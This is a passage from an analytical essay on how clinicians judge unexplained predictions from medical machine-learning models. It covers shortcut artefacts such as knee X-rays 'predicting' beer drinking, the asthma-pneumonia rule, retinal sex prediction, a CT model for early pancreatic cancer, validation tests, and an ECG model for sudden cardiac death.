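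The consequences of an error matter partly because clinicians fear one kind of mistake more than the other. Sax, Sturmer and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation*, asked emergency doctors in California about a planned model to help decide which patients with heart failure could safely go home. One doctor would not mind a "black box" after some education, provided that it leaned toward more conservative practice. Radiologists who would look at an extra spot on a model's advice but not cancel a biopsy had a similar preference. This suggests that when a prediction has no known mechanism, clinicians will accept advice to test or watch a patient more readily than advice to withhold care. A blood thinner is a less clear case, because giving it and withholding it can both do harm. Besides being cautious, clinicians have to calculate how high the risk of a clot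 must be to justify the risk of bleeding.

How much a doctor gains by checking a prediction depends on when the evidence appears. A low ejection fraction is already present at the time of the scan, so the doctor can confirm it that week. No scan can show a clot that has not yet formed, or a sudden cardiac death that an ECG model predicts months ahead. Evidence of sepsis appears gradually, so the prediction becomes easier to verify but less useful with each hour.

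Who delivers the prediction also matters. In CLOT, haematologists reviewed the model's output before the ward team heard about it. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes a similar arrangement for Sepsis Watch, another sepsis system, in which nurses monitored the model and passed their own assessment to emergency doctors. These doctors were responding to a colleague's judgement as well as the model's output, so their reactions may be weak evidence of how they would have responded to the model alone.

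### Were the overridden predictions right?

A trial can show that clinicians overrode a model without showing whether they were wrong to do so. In EAGLE, the model flagged roughly 700 patients in the intervention group, and about 350 of them had no ultrasound. If a low ejection fraction was as common in these patients as in the flagged patients who were scanned, clinicians missed about 140 cases. If clinicians mainly skipped scans for patients whose alerts were clearly mistaken, they missed far fewer. The trial's results fit either possibility. Ahmed and colleagues obscure the problem by giving 19.5% as the model's positive predictive value among patients who had an ultrasound. That figure is actually the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, so it counts everyone without a scan as not having a low ejection fraction.

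In mammography, too, Lebovitz and colleagues could not say whether ignoring the model had led to better or worse care. They describe a patient whom one radiologist had called back because of an area that the model had not marked. After further images, a second radiologist judged the area benign. The model may have been right from the start, but nobody could be sure without following the patient for years.

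Of the 213 children in CLOT whose teams refused the recommended heparin, nine (4.2%) developed clots, compared with 5.4% of flagged children in the control group. With so few clots, the difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the teams could identify the children who would be safe without heparin. Among the 74 who did get heparin, seven (9.5%) developed clots. Teams may have agreed to treat the children who worried them most, so the higher rate does not mean that heparin caused the clots. The difference was also not significant once Walker and colleagues adjusted for predicted risk.

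Even complete follow-up would not show whether each refusal was a mistake. A child with a 5% risk of a clot will probably not develop one, even if the estimate is accurate. The model's estimates can also be accurate for flagged children as a group while heparin does them more harm than good. To find out whether heparin helps these children, researchers would have to randomly assign them to receive it or not.

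The question is easier to answer for low ejection fraction. Researchers could let clinicians decide whether to act on each alert, record the decision, and then offer an ultrasound to a random sample of the patients they chose not to scan. The proportion of these patients with a low ejection fraction would show how often the dismissed alerts were correct. The Nigerian trial gave an ultrasound to every woman in its intervention group, so scanning patients regardless of the model's output is feasible, at least in a trial of that size. Researchers could have answered the question in that trial by asking clinicians, before each ultrasound, whether they would have ordered one.

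## Unfamiliar associations that proved real, false or misleading

Later research has at least partly shown whether a few unfamiliar associations were genuine. Some had nothing to do with the body. Some were true of the patients in the records but would have misled a doctor who used them to decide on treatment. Others reflected something real in the body that doctors had overlooked. All of them seemed odd at first, so oddness did not help distinguish one kind from another.

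### Beer and knee X-rays

In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire reported that neural networks could predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from a collection of over 25,000 made for osteoarthritis research. According to ZME Science, the accuracy was 73% for beer and 63% for beans. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many people abstained. If 70% of the people drank beer, for example, guessing that everyone did would be right 70% of the time. But the results were statistically significant, so the networks had found an association.

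Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* attributes neural networks' predictions of beer drinking to cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, rather than to an effect of beer on the knee. If people near one clinic drink less beer than people near another, a network can make a fair prediction of who drinks by recognising the clinic. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Some of the cues may have been anatomical, since men tend to have larger bones and may drink more beer, but Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said the problem went beyond clues to race or gender.

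The team had little success removing the suspected cues. When the researchers prevented a network from using one cue, it relied on another that it had previously ignored. Heat maps did not help either, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes those that accompanied the bean predictions as spurious.

The senior researcher, Peter Schilling, is an orthopaedic surgeon, and medical knowledge made the error obvious, because a knee does not reveal what a person drinks. If the same networks had predicted which patients would need a knee replacement, the same cues might have produced similar accuracy, and a surgeon would have had no reason to object.

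### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule, learned from patient records, that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors would expect the opposite, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule was correct for the patients in the records because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population.

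Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, that intensive care cuts this to 8%, and that 11% of other patients die. A model fitted to the records will estimate the risk for asthmatics at 8%, which is accurate as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. If a doctor sends an asthmatic patient home because of that estimate, the patient's risk becomes 20%.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. The team still chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma but couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

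Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the patients two decades later with a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic and from a few pairs of them:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + contributions from pairs

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at and, if necessary, redraw. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and adding 1 to the total raises the risk to 23%. The model's AUC was 0.86, slightly better than the 0.84 for logistic regression on the same patients.

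Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation. If they are right, the 1990s team had good reason to worry about patterns it couldn't see.

A doctor can repair the readable model by setting the contribution of asthma to zero or making it positive. Either is better than leaving it negative, but the doctor has to choose the value using medical judgement, because the records contain too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment to estimate it well.

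Identifying the problem also required judgement. None of the model's 46 inputs recorded whether a patient had gone to intensive care, so someone had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics. The explanation is very plausible, though the 2015 paper does not test it by comparing asthmatics who did and did not receive intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that other patients may not reach care as quickly, so speed may explain part of the difference.

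Whether the pattern is an error depends on what it is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the model with the pattern left in is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer needs to know how many asthmatic patients will die under the care they actually get, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

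### The hour of a blood test

The pneumonia model reflected staff decisions in another way. The dataset recorded blood urea nitrogen as zero if it was unmeasured or assumed to be normal, and the model gave these patients a lower risk. Doctors had presumably not ordered the test for people who looked well.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined this effect on a much larger scale, with 272 common laboratory tests and all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over a year. They predicted three-year survival from variables that included the time of day and the day of the week of each test. For some tests, the hour when staff ordered the test predicted survival better than the result did.

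The time at which a blood sample is taken can be more informative than the result. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospital staff usually collect samples in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A sample taken at another hour often means that a doctor or nurse was worried about the patient. The same review describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but it was at least partly due to staff testing sicker patients more often.

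The amount of data in a record is informative for the same reason. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and a general health grade from an anaesthetist. Severely ill patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones.

A model that uses the timing of tests is partly detecting clinicians' own suspicions, much as Epic's sepsis model seems to have done. Its predictions may be accurate without giving the doctor any new information. Moving a blood test from 3 a.m. to 7 a.m. would not make a patient safer, but the predictions could suddenly become wrong if the hospital changed its routine, even with no change in patients' health.

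Developers can measure how much a model depends on such patterns. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model built on 39 laboratory measurements and reports control analyses to estimate how much the pattern of testing contributed to its predictions. A clinician who sees an unfamiliar laboratory value high on a list of risk factors could reasonably ask for this analysis.

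### A patient's sex in a retinal photograph

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Doctors do not use the retina to determine sex, and few researchers had looked for sex differences in retinal photographs.

Some scepticism was reasonable at first. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) wrote that the original paper had captivated many ophthalmologists but nobody had yet replicated it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then trained another model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. The model identified sex correctly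 in 86.5% of photographs from that study and 78.6% of those from elsewhere.

The drop to 78.6% shows that some of the model's success depended on the original photographs or the people in them. But 78.6% is still far better than chance, and it is hard to think of an artefact that would produce it in both places, because men and women would have to have been photographed differently in some consistent way. There is also little room for error in the outcome, because researchers know a patient's sex with much more certainty than, for example, whether the patient had early sepsis.

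Researchers have only partly identified the visible difference between male and female retinas. Heat maps and measurements did not identify what the 2018 network had used, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. Korot and colleagues' model relied on the fovea, the spot where vision is sharpest, and another group's model drew on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but neither finding explains how the sexes differ there.

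Another approach used features that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure, such as the paths of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a simple model that predicted sex from these features had an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc than men's, and one artery ran closer to the fovea.

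This is the clinicians' main contribution to the case, and it makes the original result less mysterious. It doesn't show that the neural networks use the same features, and 0.78 is well below 0.97, although the people studied were different. Researchers have found a visible difference between men and women, but they haven't explained why women's optic discs should be more oval.

Doctors already know a patient's sex, so the ability to predict it from a retinal photograph matters more for how they interpret other predictions made from the same images. The 2018 network also estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average and predicted cardiac complications with an AUC of 0.70. Older people and men have more heart disease, so a network could make predictions about the heart that look useful by estimating age and sex, which are already in the patient's record. To judge what such a model adds,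 a doctor should compare it with a model that uses only age and sex.

### Pancreatic cancer on scans that looked normal

Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer too late to cure it. In April 2026, Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues published *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* in *Gut*. The paper presents REDMOD, a model that looks for the disease on CT scans before a tumour is visible. The scans came from patients who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer three months to about three years later, and radiologists had found nothing suspicious in the images at the time.

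REDMOD outlines the pancreas on a scan, calculates 968 measurements of its appearance and uses 40 of them. Mukherjee and colleagues trained it on 969 scans and tested it on another 493, including 63 from patients who were later diagnosed with cancer. Its AUC was 0.82, and half of the cancers it detected were on scans made at least 475 days before diagnosis. Two abdominal radiologists also read scans without knowing the outcomes. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* gives their specificity.

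| | REDMOD | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all future cancers | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Sensitivity, more than two years before diagnosis | 68.0% | 23.0% |
| Specificity | 81.1% | 92.2% |

News reports focused on REDMOD's sensitivity, which was nearly twice that of the radiologists. But REDMOD also flagged 18.9% of healthy patients, compared with 7.8% for the radiologists, and flagging more scans tends to catch more cancers. Assuming for simplicity that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width in healthy patients and future cancer patients, radiologists who flagged 18.9% of healthy patients would have caught about 60% of the cancers. REDMOD's lead would then shrink from 34 percentage points to 13. The radiologists were also fairly junior, with three years' experience after residency (Hall, 2026, *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*).

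The radiologists flagged 38.9% of the scans from patients later diagnosed with cancer and 7.8% of the healthy scans. The cancer patients' earlier scans therefore apparently contained something that doctors could sometimes detect, even though the original readers had passed them as normal. This makes it more believable that REDMOD responds to the disease.

The strongest evidence that the pattern is real is that the patients went on to develop cancer, while the comparison group remained free of it for at least three years. REDMOD also classified 90–92% of patients the same way when it analysed another scan made some months earlier. Random noise in a single scan is therefore an unlikely explanation, but an artefact could be just as consistent if both scans were made on the same scanner.

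Part of what REDMOD detects could be the effect of age on the pancreas. The patients with cancer were 69 years old on average and the comparison group 64, according to BMJ Group, although the researchers had matched the groups by age, sex and scan date. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* reports that an earlier model from Mukherjee and colleagues had an AUC of 0.98 on 155 scans from people later diagnosed with cancer and 265 from controls. The two models differ in several ways, but REDMOD's lower AUC of 0.82 in a larger study suggests that the earlier figure was too optimistic.

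Mukherjee and colleagues call REDMOD "mechanistically grounded". They found that 90% of its 40 measurements came from filtered images that separate fine from coarse texture, and that these measurements predicted cancer better than unfiltered ones (AUC 0.82 compared with 0.74). This shows which image properties the prediction depends on but not what is happening in the tissue to produce them, so REDMOD still lacks an established mechanism in the sense used here. Examining tissue from patients REDMOD had flagged would be a more direct way to find one.

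Even if the signal is genuine, most of REDMOD's positive results will be false. In the test set, it correctly flagged 46 patients and wrongly flagged about 81, for a positive predictive value of 36%. That value would fall to about 4% if 1% of the patients scanned were going to develop cancer. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that doctors have no agreed procedure for following up a flagged patient whose pancreas looks normal, and that the team is preparing a prospective study, AI-PACED.

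### Testing at other hospitals

External validation is the usual test for an artefact, and it works well when the artefact is specific to one hospital. Signs of disease should be the same at every hospital, so a model that uses them should keep most of its accuracy elsewhere. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) summarises two examples. Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's chest X-rays did worse at other hospitals because they had learned to recognise the hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that nearly perfect detectors of COVID-19 depended on cues such as the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray.

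A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital without relying on an artefact, because patients and equipment also differ between hospitals. The retinal models, for example, lost accuracy on new photographs, although the sex difference seems to be real.

A more serious problem is that testing a model at other hospitals cannot expose an artefact they all share. If hospitals everywhere send asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, asthma will predict survival everywhere. If wards everywhere take routine blood samples in the morning, a test at 3 a.m. will be a bad sign in all of them. *SHORTKIT-ML* gives another example, in which models detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model could succeed at a hundred hospitals, with doctors growing more confident in it each time, and still fail on the patients who need it, because undiagnosed patients have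 no drain.

External validation can also cover less than it seems to. Mukherjee and colleagues tested REDMOD on two outside groups of 539 and 80 people, none of whom had pancreatic cancer. REDMOD correctly classified 81.3% and 87.5% of them as negative. These results show that it does not raise many more false alarms elsewhere, but they don't show how many cancers it would find.

To detect an artefact common to different hospitals' data, researchers need to know how patients were treated, and ideally to find similar patients who were treated differently. They can't usually create such a comparison group because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, it would rarely be ethical to vary patients' care just to collect cleaner data. Asking staff how they treat the patients takes much less effort, and in the asthma case it would have been enough to alert researchers to the problem.

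### Outcomes that should be impossible to predict

The knee study used what epidemiologists call a negative-control outcome. Researchers keep the same images and method but have the model predict something the images cannot plausibly reveal. If it succeeds, the images must contain cues unrelated to the disease of interest.

If a network can predict a control outcome that X-rays shouldn't reveal, that is a warning about the data, but it doesn't show that any particular prediction is wrong. A network that can guess who drinks beer from the X-ray equipment may still detect arthritis from the joint. Failure to predict the control outcome doesn't rule out shortcuts either. A chest drain would help a model detect a collapsed lung but would probably not help it predict who likes beans, so that shortcut would go unnoticed.

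The method also depends on established medical knowledge of what is impossible to predict, and an unfamiliar association calls that knowledge into question. Before 2018, a researcher could easily have chosen the patient's sex as a negative control for retinal photographs. The model would have predicted it, and the researcher would have wrongly concluded that the photographs were contaminated.

### Shuffled labels

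Another test checks whether a model would appear to succeed even if there were nothing to find. Researchers shuffle the labels, for example by randomly reassigning "cancer" and "healthy" among patients, then train the model again and see how well it does. They repeat this many times and calculate:

p = number of shuffles in which the model does at least as well as with the true labels ÷ number of shuffles

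Wadduwage and colleagues designed a version of the permutation test for studies that take thousands of measurements from only a few sources. In one example, a model used the light scattered by *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria to distinguish strains that resist the antibiotic methicillin from those that do not, with 80.2% accuracy. But the measurements came from only five strains, two of them resistant. When the test labelled each of the ten possible pairs of strains as resistant in turn, the model did at least as well for eight of them (p = 0.80). The model had probably learned to recognise individual strains, which would work whichever pair was labelled resistant.

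With only ten arrangements, p could not have been lower than 0.10, because the true arrangement is one of the ten. Even a perfect sign of resistance would have missed the conventional threshold of 0.05. The test needs a reasonable number of independent patients or strains, which these studies often lack.

Shuffling cannot detect an artefact that is linked to the true labels. An experiment by Wadduwage and colleagues shows this, though they ran it for a different purpose. They divided pictures of clothing into two groups and tinted one group red. The p-value fell from 0.41 without the tint to 0.004 with a strong tint. The tint stood in for a genuine signal, but it could equally represent an X-ray machine used mainly for the sickest patients. Shuffling would break the link between the machine and the disease, so the model's accuracy would fall and the model would pass the test. The beer predictions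 would probably pass for the same reason.

### Removing the suspected shortcut

Researchers can test a suspected cue by removing it and checking whether the model still works. *Mask of Truth* did this by covering parts of medical images. It found strong evidence that models for chest X-rays were using irrelevant regions. The same comparison on photographs of the eye revealed no shortcut in detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The researchers warn that a model may still use the wrong feature within the correct region, which neither covering the rest of the image nor a heat map would reveal.

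Developers can remove only the cues that somebody has thought of. Removal can also fail when other inputs carry the same information, as the knee researchers discovered. If developers deleted asthma from the pneumonia data and retrained the model, it might use wheezing as a partial substitute. The readable model avoids this because a doctor can delete the contribution of asthma without changing those of the other inputs.

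Correcting for a suspected artefact can also remove real signal. If researchers standardised the colours in retinal photographs to eliminate differences between cameras, they might also eliminate part of the real difference between men and women. The resulting fall in accuracy at predicting sex would look like proof of an artefact.

### Expert review of generated images

Heat maps show which parts of an image a model relies on but not which features in those parts it uses, as in the experiment with biased models. A more direct approach is to use an image generator to produce two versions of the same patient's image, one with a higher predicted risk, and ask specialists what has changed. If a radiologist sees that the higher-risk version has thinner bones, the model is probably using age. If only the texture of the pancreas has changed, the radiologist has a specific feature to investigate.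 The same approach could be applied to ECG traces, including those that a model links to sudden cardiac death.

*RoentMod* automatically tests models by adding generated signs of a single disease to a normal chest X-ray and recording how the models' predictions change. Adding one disease also raised the probability that existing models assigned to others. A model that predicts pneumonia when only fluid has been added may be relying on how often the two occur together.

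An image generator learns from the same hospitals' images, so when it adds a disease it may also add whatever usually accompanies the disease, such as a drain or a portable scanner's blur. Specialists can describe only changes they can see, and the texture differences that REDMOD measures may be too subtle to see. Specialists may also settle on a familiar change and miss the one that matters. Even when they identify the feature correctly, they have to establish whether it predicts the disease in other patients.

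### Why these cases give no error rate

Two of the five patterns were genuine, but that proportion is not a reliable estimate for strange patterns in general, because researchers publish surprising results more readily than dull ones and teachers repeat the most memorable. The Dartmouth team chose beer and beans because the predictions would be absurd. The asthma rule became famous because it was dangerous and easy to explain. The retinal result attracted attention because it worked so well.

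Ordinary cases leave no such record. When a doctor dismisses a laboratory value as a chance correlation and the developers drop it, nobody finds out whether it was a discovery. When a doctor accepts a plausible prediction that depends on an artefact, there may never be a reason to investigate. Wadduwage and colleagues cite a review that found 294 papers in which information had leaked between the training and test data, but that figure does not show how common the problem is without the number of papers that were sound. Trials are not much more forthcoming. Only 7% of 41 randomised trials of machine learning gave details of the models' errors, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*

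To measure how often clinicians misjudge unfamiliar associations, researchers would have to list the associations as models produce them, record what clinicians think of each, and then test them all, including those nobody finds interesting. In *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, Murphy quotes the knee researchers as saying that deep learning "was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing".

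## One case in full: an unexplained electrocardiogram signal for sudden cardiac death

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues have tried to turn an unexplained prediction into a hypothesis that others can test. Their paper, *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (*Nature*, June 2026), presents a neural network that predicts sudden cardiac death from an ordinary ECG. It also reports a visible sign that nobody had described before and a guess about its cause.

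The journal also published the referees' reports and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*, which shows how experts judged an unfamiliar association before it became public. The referees saw an earlier version of the model, trained on half as much data, so its figures differ somewhat from those in the paper.

### Who needs a defibrillator

Many sudden cardiac deaths begin with ventricular tachycardia or ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers beat too fast or quiver and stop pumping blood. An implanted defibrillator can detect these rhythms and end them with a shock. *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (Obermeyer, 2025) reports that more than 300,000 Americans die suddenly from such rhythms each year, and that two-thirds of implanted defibrillators never fire. Patients whose defibrillators never fire undergo surgery, at a cost of up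 to $50,000, without benefit.

Doctors choose patients for defibrillators mainly by ejection fraction, an ultrasound measure of how well the heart pumps. They usually implant one if the patient's ejection fraction stays below 30–35% after three months of the best available drugs. This predictor has a familiar mechanism, because a weak heart often contains scar tissue that disrupts electrical signals. But it misses most of the people who die. The earlier model's test data show why (the numbers of deaths are calculated from the rates in the review file).

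| Ejection fraction | ECGs | Sudden cardiac death within a year | Share of all such deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% or lower | 1,922 | 4.4% (about 84) | 18% |
| Above 35% | 17,631 | 0.8% (about 141) | 30% |
| Not recorded | 69,861 | 0.3% (about 238) | 51% |

The table counts ECGs, and one person may have several. About half of the deaths followed ECGs from people with no recorded ejection fraction. Among those with a measurement, more deaths occurred above the threshold than below it because so many more people were above it, a problem that a better ultrasound machine would not solve.

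### The Swedish data and the locked test set

The team obtained 441,614 ECGs from the Swedish region of Halland and linked them to death certificates. They used a standard 64-layer network. Obermeyer thinks the interesting part is the data, and says of the network, "There's nothing interesting about it," in Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*.

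Sudden cardiac death is rare, so the team also trained the network on two related tasks. The first was to distinguish sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths among people who died within a year, which should make the network less likely to simply recognise very ill people. The second was to estimate the ejection fraction of people who had had an ultrasound, which builds in some established cardiology.

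Before starting, the researchers set aside 40% of the data. They developed the model on 30% and tested it on the other 30%. When *Nature* invited a revision, they told the editor they would retrain the model on the 60% they had used, freeze it, and run it on the 40% that nobody on the team had opened. They acknowledged that the result might cause the editor to reconsider. The published figures below come from Patient Care's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026).

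| | Earlier model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish ECGs in the test set | 89,414 | 119,541 |
| AUC for sudden cardiac death | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Share of ECGs classed as high risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Yearly sudden cardiac death, high-risk ECG | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Yearly sudden cardiac death, reduced ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |

Performance rose on the new data, probably because the final model had twice as much training data. The rise is good evidence against overfitting, because performance should have dropped if the team had unconsciously tuned the model to its first test set.

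Of the published high-risk group, 86.1% did not have a known reduced ejection fraction. Some had never had it measured, but the model also identified people with a measured, normal ejection fraction whose yearly rate of sudden cardiac death was 6.4%. These people would not qualify for a defibrillator under existing criteria.

The model still misses most sudden deaths. The earlier version's high-risk group contained 20.4% of them, hardly more than the 18.1% that occurred among people with reduced ejection fraction. The published version's high-risk group is larger and at higher risk. It would contain about 30% of sudden deaths if the overall death rate was the same as in the earlier data.

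These percentages are also based on a small number of deaths. In the earlier test data, which included people who already had defibrillators, the 538 ECGs that preceded a sudden cardiac death came from only 112 people. The comparison between 7.0% and 4.6% is therefore less certain than a test set of 119,541 ECGs might suggest.

A locked test set can't reveal an artefact that is present throughout the region's records. The cardiologist John Mandrola raises this possibility with Joe Marine and Vinay Prasad in *Can AI tell you who needs an ICD?* About 5% of the people in the data had a defibrillator when they had their ECG, and the device can leave marks on the trace. A network could learn to recognise those marks, and so detect which patients a doctor was already worried about.

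The review file largely answers this, because it shows that the team left people with defibrillators out of both the training data and the main performance figures. It doesn't make clear how the team handled people with ordinary pacemakers, which also change the trace. JMM and his co-authors say the paper does not mention pacing.

### Tests in the United States and Taiwan

The team then ran the model, without retraining it, on ECGs from a large American health system. The records did not identify sudden cardiac deaths, so the outcome was a recorded episode of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. The published AUC was 0.822. Among the 2.2% of ECGs that the model rated riskiest, 29.1% preceded such an episode within a year, compared with 3.8% overall. In a Taiwanese hospital registry, the model distinguished people who later had an arrhythmic cardiac arrest from controls with an AUC of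 0.767.

The first referee was not impressed by these tests because the American outcome was only a surrogate for sudden death and the Taiwanese patients, who had come to an emergency department, were unlike the Swedish population. The referee called the comparisons "forced" and suggested moving some to the supplement or dropping them.

Obermeyer and colleagues kept the tests, with more prominent warnings. They argued that every measure of sudden cardiac death is flawed in a different way. Death certificates include some deaths that were unrelated to heart rhythm, and hospitals record an arrhythmia only if someone is monitoring the patient when it happens. The Taiwanese registry had detailed reviews of each case but was small. An artefact of Swedish death certificates would be unlikely to predict arrhythmias on American monitors, so the team seems right to have kept the tests.

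They are weaker evidence of how the model would work in practice. The second referee asked how a new hospital would know which patients to class as high risk. In response, the team applied the Swedish risk threshold everywhere. At that threshold, the earlier model flagged 22.6% of the American ECGs, compared with 1.8% of the Swedish ones. Of the flagged American ECGs, 10.9% preceded a recorded arrhythmia. An American hospital using the Swedish threshold would have to follow up more than a fifth of these ECGs. The published figure of 29.1% is for a much smaller group, which a hospital could identify only by first ranking its own patients.

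### Deaths that the model should not predict

A network trained on death certificates might detect people who are about to die from any cause, most of whom a defibrillator would not help. The team therefore used the Taiwanese case reviews for what they call a placebo test. If the model detects the risk of arrhythmia in particular, it should predict cardiac arrests caused by arrhythmia much better than arrests with other causes. The earlier model had an AUC of 0.769 for the arrhythmic arrests and only 0.585 for the others.

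The second referee found this analysis interesting and asked only for additional performance measures. But the same referee noticed that in the Swedish data, as predicted risk rose, recorded arrhythmias made up a smaller share of the bad outcomes and sudden deaths without a recorded arrhythmia made up a larger share. The referee asked whether the highest-risk group contained more deaths that a defibrillator could not have prevented.

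Obermeyer and colleagues suggested instead that arrhythmias in the highest-risk patients may kill before anyone can record them. They built a simulation in which doctors recorded about 10% fewer arrhythmias in the riskiest tenth of patients, and it produced a similar decline. The result shows that their explanation is possible, but it doesn't rule out the referee's. The revised paper mentions both.

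Other figures support the referee's worry. *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, a set of slides by Obermeyer and Gossen, includes a regression table of pre-publication results. The table implies that about 29% of high-risk patients without a defibrillator died from any cause within a year, and about 6% died of sudden cardiac death. For low-risk patients, the figures were about 5% and 0.4%. High-risk patients were about 13 times as likely to die of sudden cardiac death, but also about five times as likely to die of other causes. The model is more specific to sudden death than a general measure of illness would be, but much less specific than the Taiwanese test suggests.

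JMM and his co-authors make a similar point from a survival graph in the paper's supplement. They read it as showing that a quarter of the high-risk group died within three months, and they infer that many of these people had their ECG during a serious illness. Cardiologists seldom implant a defibrillator in someone who is likely to die soon of something else.

### Morphing a low-risk heartbeat

A doctor cannot learn from these tests what the network detects, and a heat map would show only where on the trace to look. The team instead trained a second network to redraw a heartbeat so that the first network would rate it as riskier.

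The second network is a variational autoencoder. It compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, *z*, and learns to draw a realistic heartbeat, *g(z)*, from such a list. The first network then supplies a risk, *f*, for the drawing. In its simplest form, morphing repeats one small change many times:

new *z* = old *z* + small step × (direction in which *f(g(z))* rises fastest)

The result is a sequence of traces in which a real patient's low-risk heartbeat gradually becomes a high-risk one. The autoencoder is essential because the researchers could probably raise the predicted risk with meaningless jitter if they changed the trace directly. Redrawing it from *z* keeps every trace in the sequence close to something a heart could produce.

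Earlier researchers had used related methods on pictures. Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, altered retinal photographs to find out how a network recognised swelling caused by diabetes. Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Obermeyer's co-authors, had studied court decisions in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They found that an algorithm given only a defendant's mug shot could account for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whom to jail. They morphed synthetic faces from low to high predicted risk of detention and asked people to describe what had changed.

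*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) recommends showing such altered images to a panel from several disciplines, because a visible difference may reflect patients' social circumstances rather than their disease. The generator can also introduce artifacts. *ExECG* (2026) describes an altered ECG that raised a model's predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.05% to 77% but also contained irregularities with no clear connection to the condition.

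### The slurred wave in lead aVL

Some of the changes were familiar to cardiologists. The high-risk heartbeats showed left axis deviation (a leftward tilt in the heart's overall electrical direction) and another known pattern that can accompany poor blood supply to the heart. It is reassuring that the method found these patterns, since nobody had specified them in advance.

The new sign was in aVL, one of the 12 views, or leads, of a standard ECG. As the heart's lower chambers activate, a normal trace in this lead rises to a sharp peak, the R wave, then drops below the baseline in an S wave before it recovers. In the high-risk version, the descent from the peak was slurred, taking longer and never going below the baseline.

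To check this in real ECGs, the team calculated how much the voltage changed from each instant to the next (the first difference) and how much that change itself changed (the second difference). Both are low in a slurred wave. According to the slides, these measurements predicted sudden death or dangerous arrhythmias in Sweden, Taiwan and California. One slide describes the sign as "pretty obvious (ex post)".

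The first referee called the finding "striking and almost startling" and was surprised that a single lead mattered so much. The referee asked whether the sign reappeared when the team repeated the morphing, and how well the model would do with lead aVL alone. The second referee thought that the prediction work resembled earlier publications but that the new sign made the paper extraordinary.

The team had already repeated the morphing several times, and changes in aVL had consistently stood out. They then trained 12 new models, one for each lead. The aVL model had an AUC of 0.79, the others ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, and the full model had 0.84. The slurring measurements also worked about equally well in most leads. So the referee's suspicion was correct. The information is spread across the ECG, and aVL is just where people can see it most easily. The team said the result had challenged their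 own belief.

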